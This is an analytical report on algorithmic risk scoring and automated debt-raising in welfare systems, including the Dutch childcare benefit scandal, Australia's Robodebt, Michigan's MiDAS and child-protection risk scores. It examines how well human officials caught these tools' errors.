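| Dutch citizens | 79% | 96% |
| Average income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Have a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

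Part of this imbalance comes from the benefit itself, because people on low incomes receive the largest amounts and can run up the largest debts. The analysis could not determine how much each indicator contributed, because the indicators affected one another and their weights kept changing.

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, and the department's director did not concede until April 2019 that this answer had been incomplete. The government later argued to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because not having Dutch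 citizenship raised an applicant's risk score. The argument also seems inconsistent with the state secretary's endorsement of the regulator's conclusions in July 2020, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (7 December 2021).

Each claim received a score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05 and more than 90% of claims below 0.2. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims, but the number depended on how many staff were free, so a claim with a given score might be reviewed in one month and not in another. The department told the regulator in one account that officials received the 100 highest-scoring claims, and in another that they checked, in principle, every claim above 0.8 and then the next highest. If the first account meant 100 a month, it can't have been true throughout, because the model selected about 26,000 childcare claims over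 its lifetime, an average of more than 300 a month.

When a new claim was selected for review, the department held back payment until an official had finished the review, which sometimes took months. If a parent had asked for a change to an existing claim, the department kept paying the old amount and held back only the increase. Amnesty International describes selection as suspending benefits, which fits new claims better than existing ones.

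### What the reviewer could see

Amnesty International found that reviewing officials received no information about why a claim had a high score. The tax authority admitted in a written statement, quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the official did not know why the system had selected a case. In the letter of 26 November 2021, Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that reviewers did not know the score either. They may still have known that the claim counted as risky, since the department stored these tasks under the heading "high risk", but it is unclear whether reviewers saw that heading.

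The department could have told reviewers more. The regulator obtained eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019 that list the model's indicators and the points attached to them, although Amnesty International calls the model a "black box". The department could have used a scorecard to tell a reviewer that a claim stood out because, say, the childcare centre was far from the parent's home. This explanation would have been rough, but it would have given the reviewer something specific to check.

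Reviewers had the details the parent had entered, and they could telephone the parent or ask for contracts, invoices and bank statements. They could also see the applicant's nationality, which affects whether a foreign resident qualifies. This information let them judge whether the evidence met the legal conditions. But they did not know what had raised the claim's score, so they could not judge whether the model's selection of the claim was justified, close the case once they had found an innocent explanation, or tell a parent who asked what had prompted the check.

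An official who sees a risk score of 0.95 may go looking for a fault, which is a reason to hide the score. But an official who doesn't know what looked wrong has to check everything. The more documents an official requested, the more likely it was that one would be missing, and under the all-or-nothing rule a parent could lose the whole benefit over one missing document.

Reviewers could choose whether to ask for a few documents or for full evidence covering a longer period. They could also mark a parent for "deviating treatment", which sent every later claim or change to manual review, and their instructions did not settle when to do this. But they had little room to treat a small shortfall less severely than a large one.

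*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency that succeeded the department, gives an idea of how thorough the reviews were. Agency staff read a sample of old files, including 100 childcare claims that officials had stopped after the model selected them. Officials had asked for evidence in 92 of these cases and received no complete answer in 88. By law they then had to send a reminder and wait for a second deadline to pass before stopping the benefit. They sent a reminder in six of the 88 cases. Thirty of the 100 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them succeeded.

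A person made each decision, but many decisions apparently depended on whether the parents' documents had arrived. Some parents sent their documents and still lost the benefit because the department failed to record the documents properly.

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the claims the model selected. That share is a poor measure of the model's precision because it counts a parent who missed one letter, or underpaid the childcare centre by €40, as a correct flag. Few claimants challenged the decisions. About 93,000 selected claims for childcare and rent benefit led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals.

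Reviewers also had no good way to improve the model. Their decisions became its training examples, but they could hardly warn the analysts about a misleading indicator when they did not know which indicators had influenced the model's output. The 2022 analysis recommended regular exchanges between reviewers and analysts.

### From selection to debt

In the invented example, the mother asks for more hours of childcare in July, which puts her claim into the model's monthly run. Her low income, lack of a partner and small share of the costs all raise the score. The department keeps paying the old amount and holds back the increase.

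The official who opens her file sees none of this. He asks for her contract, invoices and bank statements since January, and they show payments of €200 where he expected €240. He concludes that she had no right to the benefit, and the department demands €5,760.

She can't afford the standard instalment plan, so she asks for one based on her income. The department first considers whether the debt arose from "intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty International, the department assumed this by default when it had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a further letter to parliament dated 8 December, concedes that officials often gave this label without enough evidence, or too readily once a debt passed a certain amount. Parents with the label could not get an income-based plan. The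 tax authority could then collect by force, even if that left a family below the subsistence level. In some cases it also refused to cooperate with a voluntary debt settlement.

By the agency's count, the model selected 26,054 childcare claims, of which 3,085 (12%) ended with this label. If the official also marked the mother for deviating treatment, her next request would go straight to another reviewer, whatever the model's score.

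### The model, the fraud teams and the law

The model was one of several ways parents could end up with such a debt. Another was an investigation by the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), an anti-fraud team that the tax authority set up in 2013. CAF looked for "facilitators", people or organisations suspected of arranging fraud for others, and often investigated childcare agencies. The department could then review the parents who used a suspected agency. As early as 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the department's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

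People chose these targets, and they used nationality more crudely than the model did. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to look into all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. From July 2013 the department also planned monthly searches of applicants' nationalities to spot unusual activity. The regulator could not establish how often the department ran these searches, because an employee had deleted the results.

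The two routes were less separate than the government first said. A screening team that helped to start CAF investigations had added the model's risk scores to its assessments and could pass them on, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter of 21 April. The letter corrected the ministry's December 2021 statement to parliament that the CAF investigations had not used the model.

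Officials applied the all-or-nothing rule to cases from both routes. The courts could have softened the rule, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the strict reading until October 2019. The 2020 inquiry concluded that the law had not required such severity, and it criticised the administrative courts for helping to keep the strict reading in place.

The government gives much the same explanation for the size of the debts. In its letter of 8 December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën said that people with high scores ran a greater risk of a large correction because officials applied the law too strictly afterwards. On this account, how much people could lose depended on how strictly officials read the law after the model had selected them for review.

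The agency's study supports that division. It compared claims selected by the model with claims that officials had reviewed only because the amount was large. Of the 500 childcare claimants in the model's sample, 146 were later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other sample. These figures exclude a group chosen because they were already recognised as victims. The study found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly, although they did mark those parents for future checks more often. Agency staff read the cases but did not reassess any decision, and two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison also can't show that either group was treated fairly, since both could have been treated equally badly.

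The model probably selected only a minority of the victims, roughly 29% at most. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* puts the number of people selected for either benefit at more than 80,000, of whom about 5,500 were recognised victims. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 19,000 parents had received compensation of at least €30,000. The 5,500 would be 29% of that group, but the true share is probably lower because the government went on recognising victims afterwards. Some of the 5,500 may also have got into trouble through another check.

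The model still did harm. It brought thousands of parents into a punishing process that they might otherwise have avoided, and it selected non-citizens and single parents far out of proportion to their numbers. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry in 2024, concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma, and that the department had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. But selecting claims at random would have spread the debts more evenly without reducing them, whereas a proportionate reading of the law would have reduced them however officials chose the claims.

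### Compensation in 2026

The government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. By June 2021 some 42,000 people had come forward, and the government had made 19,000 payments totalling at least €570 million. Parents who suffered greater losses can claim more, and this part of the programme is still unfinished.

The government had completed nearly all full assessments of parents' cases before 2026, according to its progress report of 18 September, published as 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The government aims to offer a settlement to every parent entitled to additional compensation by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling many of these claims was settling about 300 a month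 and needed to reach at least 675. That implies a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take almost three years to clear at the September rate. In a letter of 12 October, published as 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the government again described the target as under pressure.

Money also doesn't resolve the cases of children taken into care. Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, two affected parents, recently got their daughters Nora and Zoë, aged 12 and 13, back from foster care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to reassess the files of all children taken into care in affected families, but will not do so for now. Without those reassessments, it is hard to know how often the debts contributed to a child's removal.

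On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling in a case brought by the children of one affected parent. The court held the State liable for the harm the children themselves had suffered, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions to the government.

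## What happened when Australia took officials out of debt checks?

Australia removed officials from most of its checks on past benefit payments, whereas in the Netherlands an official decided every childcare claim that the risk model selected. Under the scheme Australians call Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared recipients' declared income with tax records and demanded money from people who could not explain a difference. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

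### How officers used to check a mismatch

The department had matched its data with the tax office's for years. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, usually as one figure for a long period, while recipients told Centrelink what they had earned each fortnight. The totals often differed. Some people had under-reported their earnings, but others had irregular shifts or pay periods that did not match Centrelink's fortnights.

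Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to look for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records, and the department might claim a debt only after that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, describes this process in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

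Even before Australia took officials out of debt checks, officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but in limited circumstances and often with that person's agreement. Tenille Collins, a compliance manager, testified that staff also checked with employers more often before sending notices, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed royal commission hears* (2023).

In 2015 the government approved a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. Officers investigating 20,000 a year would have needed about 43 years to finish. The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, which depended on keeping staff time to a minimum.

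Under the new process, software compared the records and the department sent the recipient a letter about the difference. The recipient had to go online and either confirm the employer's figure or correct it. If they confirmed it, did not reply or could not supply acceptable evidence, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty. Recipients now had to disprove debts that officers would previously have had to establish.

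Many people could not document their earnings. The department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people had to respond online, and it sent many letters to addresses where former recipients no longer lived. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some of those who later logged on confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without having been warned that the software would then average it.

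### A debt made by averaging

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly declaring zero earnings each time. To keep the sums simple, assume she could earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and that each dollar above that would reduce her payment by 50 cents.

Her employer gives the tax office the right total but names the whole financial year as the period of employment. The software then makes three calculations:

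- Average income: A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.50 = A$425 a fortnight
- Debt: A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

She owes nothing, yet a 10% penalty would add A$552.50 to the debt. Averaging wrongly assumes that she earned the A$26,000 evenly over the year, which moves half her wages into the months when she had none. The income figure and the arithmetic are both correct. If she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, averaging would have given the right answer. An officer following the old process would have asked the employer for pay records and seen when she stopped work.

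Under Australian law, benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that help arrived when they were short of money. Averaging therefore replaced Parliament's test with a different one, as well as introducing some inaccuracy.

The department fully launched the online system in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The software also sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as separate businesses and counted the wages twice. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones or how much they owed.

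By then newspapers had run many stories about people who first heard of their debt from a debt collector. They also reported a young man's suicide. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

### The staff who remained

The scheme never removed officials entirely. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to claim a debt if the recipient did not respond. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised objections with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. According to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, she wrote that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed and that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". The online system first had a limited release in July 2016, so Taylor was apparently describing cases that officers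 still handled themselves.

Taylor tried again in February 2017, writing directly to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, that staff now assessed income and calculated debts very differently. Ministers were telling the public that nothing had changed. A government minister later praised her in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*, which quotes Taylor as saying "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers".

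When recipients did reach a compliance officer, the officer had been told to send them back to the website. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of short-term and agency workers to deal with enquiries. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, one worker said staff were "supposed to put the responsibility back on the customer". The agency denied that people working on income reviews had to meet weekly targets.

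Luke Baker was better placed, since he was an authorised review officer whose job was to reconsider disputed decisions. He told the Royal Commission that the debt team used to explain each debt, but that under Robodebt the explanations were missing and the debts seemed "bizarre or magical". The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* also reports his evidence that the department did not train staff to review averaged decisions. The Dutch reviewers could at least judge the evidence for a claim, even though they did not know why the model had selected it, whereas Baker could not see what a debt was based on.

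*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) collects anonymous accounts from other staff. One said that managers had told workers who objected to "shut up and just do our job". Another said they were so exhausted by distressed callers that they "stopped questioning decisions" they knew were wrong. A third said that staff had cancelled a client's A$10,000 debt in about 55 minutes, while she stayed on the phone, because she had said she would kill herself. Nobody has tested these accounts the way lawyers tested the public evidence. If the third account is accurate, someone in the department could cancel a debt within an hour, but most people never reached that person.

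Managers also found it hard to resist. Collins had complained in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. In December 2016 she had one of the automated processes switched off, and it stayed off until late 2017. The Canberra Times reported her testimony that when she admitted this to a senior executive, the executive screamed at her for about an hour. A later public service inquiry found that intimidating leaders had made employees feel unable to raise risks, according to SBS. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports a lawsuit by the compliance officer Jeannie-Marie Blake, who alleges that she was mistreated after objecting to averaging.

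### Why warnings and rulings changed so little

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging did not fit a law that assessed income by the fortnight. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, the paper for Cabinet said that no new legislation would be needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

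Recipients could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because the tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed each ruling in that person's case, for example by recalculating the debt from other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It should have referred these rulings to Social Services, which could have appealed if it thought they were wrong. An appeal might have settled the question for everyone. The first level of the tribunal did not publish its decisions, which made it easier for Human Services to ignore them and harder for other recipients to learn that somebody had already won.

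The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry in 2017. Social Services gave him its 2014 legal advice along with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. In his April report, he concluded that the system calculated accurate debts from the information available, and he did not question whether averaging was legal. Ministers used the report to answer their critics. In August 2018 a law firm advised Social Services in draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

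In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that March that averaging could not prove the debt, but Human Services continued the scheme and avoided a ruling by dropping her debt, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023) reports that Holmes was incredulous that the department took a sworn statement from Masterton's solicitor about her case more seriously than recipients' own complaints. Holmes said the statement was weaker evidence than an ordinary recipient phoning to say they had declared their income correctly.

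A second case, Amato, ended the practice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income over exactly matching periods. The government settled the case, and the court declared the debt invalid. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer claim debts based solely on averaged tax data.

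### Compensation and the corruption findings

In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. In 2021 a court approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two recipients used them to reopen the settlement, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

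The government settled again in September 2025, and Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier payment. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. Many can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,000 or A$1,750) or an individual assessment. The administrator expects to finish by July 2028. Relatives who developed a psychiatric illness because of someone's death can also claim if a debt contributed materially to that death.

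People get nothing if they answered the first letter with details of their income and the department calculated their debts from those details. Some of them objected that they had done nothing wrong and had suffered too, though their debts, unlike averaged debts, were based on evidence about their income.

Because the parties settled, no court decided whether officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which requires knowledge of the illegality or reckless indifference to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for ministers. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally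 misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Macdonald notes that Wilson had raised concerns about averaging in an email in January 2015.

The anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for allowing Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the proposal no longer said that legislation was needed. That is a failure of ministerial duty, whereas the anti-corruption body had to decide whether conduct met a statutory definition of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because some key evidence, including admissions made during its investigation, could not be used in a criminal trial.

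### Could a reviewer have made the debts lawful?

The Royal Commission said that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). It also called the system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The old process supports the commission's view, since an officer who spoke to recipients and obtained pay records could discover that a mismatch was innocent.

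But officials worked on the debts in the manual version of 2015, and it produced them by the same faulty reasoning. If the department had required an officer to approve every averaged debt, the officer in the warehouse worker's case would have seen a true annual income, a correct division by 26 and an unanswered letter. Approval would have added no evidence of what she earned in any fortnight, so the debt would still have been unlawful.

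He could have helped her by obtaining the pay records. But that would have returned the department to its old process, in which officers used the data match to decide whom to investigate, not as proof in itself. Each case would have cost far more, and the government could not have pursued 866,857 discrepancies nearly as fast as planned. A conscientious officer could also have refused to approve the debt. Taylor's experience suggests that the officer would have had little support, and a refusal would have protected only the people whose files reached that officer.

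### When the law changed and the software didn't

In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government promised to put people "back at the centre of human services". Officials already took part in every decision to cancel a job seeker's payment for repeatedly breaking the rules of the Targeted Compliance Framework, but hundreds of those cancellations were unlawful.

The framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job searches or other required tasks. Private employment services, which the government pays to help people find work, record most failures as demerits. A job seeker can enter a penalty stage after five demerits and two checks on whether they can manage the tasks. An official at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, then investigates each further failure. The third penalty is cancellation, after which the person goes at least four weeks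 without payment and must apply again.

Before April 2022, the official had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the law required the government to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may", so an official who found no excuse now had to consider whether cancellation was right in that person's circumstances. It might not be if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

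Nobody changed the software, so it kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse. The officials did not consider the second question either. The Ombudsman found that 964 people unlawfully lost their payments this way before the government paused such cancellations in July 2024.

The mistake began when the law was drafted. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) believed the new wording only described what officials already did. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important", but accepted DEWR's assurance that processes could stay the same. Later quality checks had little chance of finding the error because both agencies assumed the automated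 step was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on something else, and DEWR took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

Officials changed many outcomes on the question they did consider. Between April 2022 and July 2024 they investigated 18,170 alleged failures and overturned 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Common reasons were illness and confusion about the date, time or place of an appointment. The true number of wrongly recorded failures could be higher, because employment services passed on little useful background and the result depended heavily on how well people could explain their troubles to an official they had never met.

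Asking the missing question would probably have changed the outcome of most of the unlawful cancellations too. When DEWR reviewed them, it decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment under a lawful decision. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or 68%. Staff reviewing the cases after public criticism may have been more generous than an official would have been at the time. But the Ombudsman thought the process was unfair to job seekers, because those DEWR turned down had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' own mistake. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment services.

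The 2022 law had also required DEWR's secretary to set out protections for people who used digital employment services. DEWR had a draft when the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, but the secretary postponed it so that it would be consistent with a wider reform of automated decision-making. It was still unfinished in August 2025. By then a review by the consultancy Deloitte had found that the framework's computer system was increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. In December 2025 it was still holding back the cancellations by hand.

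## Do officials catch the tool's errors?

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, officials overturned 27% of the alleged failures they investigated. That figure doesn't include the errors they missed. To judge how well officials check a tool, we need the catch rate, which is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that they correct. Agencies rarely know it, because someone would have to work out the right answer in every case, including those in which the official agreed with the tool. Agencies can more easily count how often officials override the tool, but an override rate of only 1% could mean that officials are careless or that the tool is very accurate.

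### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud among people claiming unemployment benefit and to impose penalties. In many cases no official looked at the file. In others, the system flagged suspected fraud and an investigator took over. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

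| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators probably account for some of the gap, but it is hard to say how much. The state did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received the ones with stronger evidence. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions. Finally, the table covers only people who were penalized, so it leaves out flags that investigators examined and dismissed.

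The share of wrong flags that investigators caught depends on how many of the flags they received were wrong. Suppose the computer was wrong 85% of the time in their cases too. Of every 100 flags they received, 85 would be wrong and 15 right. If they upheld all 15 correct flags, and 44% of everything they upheld was wrong, they must have upheld about 12 wrong flags and caught the other 73, or 86% of the wrong flags. But if only 44% of the flags they received were wrong, they could have caught none of them.

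Investigators upheld roughly 9,900 fraud findings that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reversed. The main reason for the reversals was income averaging. The agency had spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks and used the result as evidence that someone had worked while claiming benefit. By May 2017 it had reviewed about half of the cases that had involved staff, and averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor disallowed the practice after the original decisions. As under Australia's Robodebt scheme, an official who accepted averaging had no reason to question the result.

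New evidence explains most of the other reversals. In 15% of them the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% it had received information after making the original decision. Judges also reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in ordinary appeals, where claimants often bring new facts, in the year to September 2016.

A reversal doesn't mean the claimant had a right to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Those people did not deserve a fraud penalty, but the agency could properly reclaim the overpayment, so not all of them were wrongly excluded. The agency's statement is hard to check, though, because if it can't prove from quarterly wages that someone worked in a particular week, it can't use them to work out how much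 benefit that person was due for that week.

An earlier state review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review*, put the error rate at 93% but covered only some of the computer's findings. The agency had reviewed more than 20,000 computer-only cases in 2016. If the 93% applies to about half of the eventual 40,195 cases, a reversal rate of about 77% in the other half would give the overall 85%, so the two figures are compatible. The agency's count of all cases also rose from roughly 50,000 in May 2017 to 62,784 in August, so the division between computer-only and investigated cases may be less firm than the table suggests.

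### Flags and profiles in Poland and the Netherlands

Michigan's investigators often had little information besides wage reports. A clerk who meets the person should be better placed to catch errors, but the procedure may not let them use what they learn. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles after an interview at a job centre. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes an interview with fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work offered 22 options, and a clerk who understood someone's situation still had to fit it into one of them.

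The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) found that profiling shut many people out of job programmes and gave them no right of appeal. If the clerk missed a wrong profile, the person therefore had no formal way to challenge it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and recommended a right to appeal against the profile.

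Amsterdam's Smart Check model marked some welfare applications as worth investigating, a choice that caseworkers had previously made themselves. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the software showed caseworkers which data had led to the label, whereas the officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims had no such explanation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias and outperform caseworkers.

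The city tested Smart Check on live applications from April to July 2023 and then abandoned it. Accounts of the result conflict. A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. Amsterdam's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results as positive on the chosen measures. It attributes the end of the project to the city council's concerns about bias and personal data, which echoed those of a council of affected residents. Both accounts could be partly right, since a model can do well on some measures and badly on others. But the pilot was mainly meant to test whether software could choose which applications to investigate, so it is weaker evidence of whether caseworkers would catch the software's mistakes.

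At another Dutch agency, UWV, which pays unemployment benefit, officials did leave benefits unchanged in most of the flagged cases they investigated. UWV tracked visitors to its websites and used an algorithm to identify claimants who might be abroad. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that it opened 3,600 investigations and changed benefits in 460 cases, or 13%. UWV said that it had stopped nobody's benefit merely because of a flag. Some of the other 87% may have been abroad without UWV being able to prove it, so that figure doesn't measure how often officials caught the tool's errors.

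### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Researchers have observed staff more closely in child protection, where officials decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them an unusual opportunity to do so. In August 2016, the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. Call screeners saw the score before recommending whether to investigate a report. If the score for removal was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

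The fault sometimes made the software read a nonzero value in a family's records as zero, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but the wrong ones tended to be too low. The screeners did not know about the problem.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared each displayed score with the one the software should have produced. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the score was too low and in about 30% of the others. If screeners had simply followed the display, reports showing the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation.

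The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reasons to send families whose scores were too low for investigation. More than half of those investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same score range. The screeners had not simply ignored the tool, either. Among reports that should have carried the supervisor rule, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

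The screeners had information that the faulty calculation left out, because they had heard the call and could open the county's own records, which still contained the correct history. They also had time to use this information, since a call and its report took 25 to 35 minutes on average. The display showed the score but not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs could have exposed the fault, because a screener might have noticed a zero that contradicted the file. But it could also have led screeners to trust the summary and stop opening the file.

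Screeners were much worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) analysed 14,475 reports from the same period of faulty scores, adjusting for the type of allegation and other details. Screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate a report whose score was too low than one that correctly showed the same score, but only about 4 points less likely to investigate one whose score was too high. Without these adjustments, De-Arteaga and colleagues had found a somewhat larger effect at the top of the scale, where screeners investigated 66% of all reports that showed the supervisor rule and 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

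De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience helped screeners compensate for wrong scores, because many had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing senior screeners, newer ones and temporary staff. Newer screeners followed the scores slightly more closely than senior ones, but the groups did not clearly differ in how well they compensated.

The screeners may have made these decisions on the merits of each call, without suspecting that the score was wrong. The county did not fix the fault until February 2019, two and a half years after it introduced the tool. Until then, screeners could protect some of the children, but the software kept producing wrong scores for others.

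### What a score changed in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare right scores with wrong ones, so they cannot show whether staff make better decisions with a score than without one. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that question, involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, about 170 social workers took turns serving in teams of about five that met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from home within two years, but only for households chosen at random.

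The software based its scores mainly on a family's past contact with child protection. It couldn't use the new allegation because the county did not send the text of incoming reports to the state servers that produced the scores. The team heard the allegation read aloud, looked at the score if there was one, and discussed the case until everyone agreed. They also consulted criminal justice and other records, and they could ignore the score.

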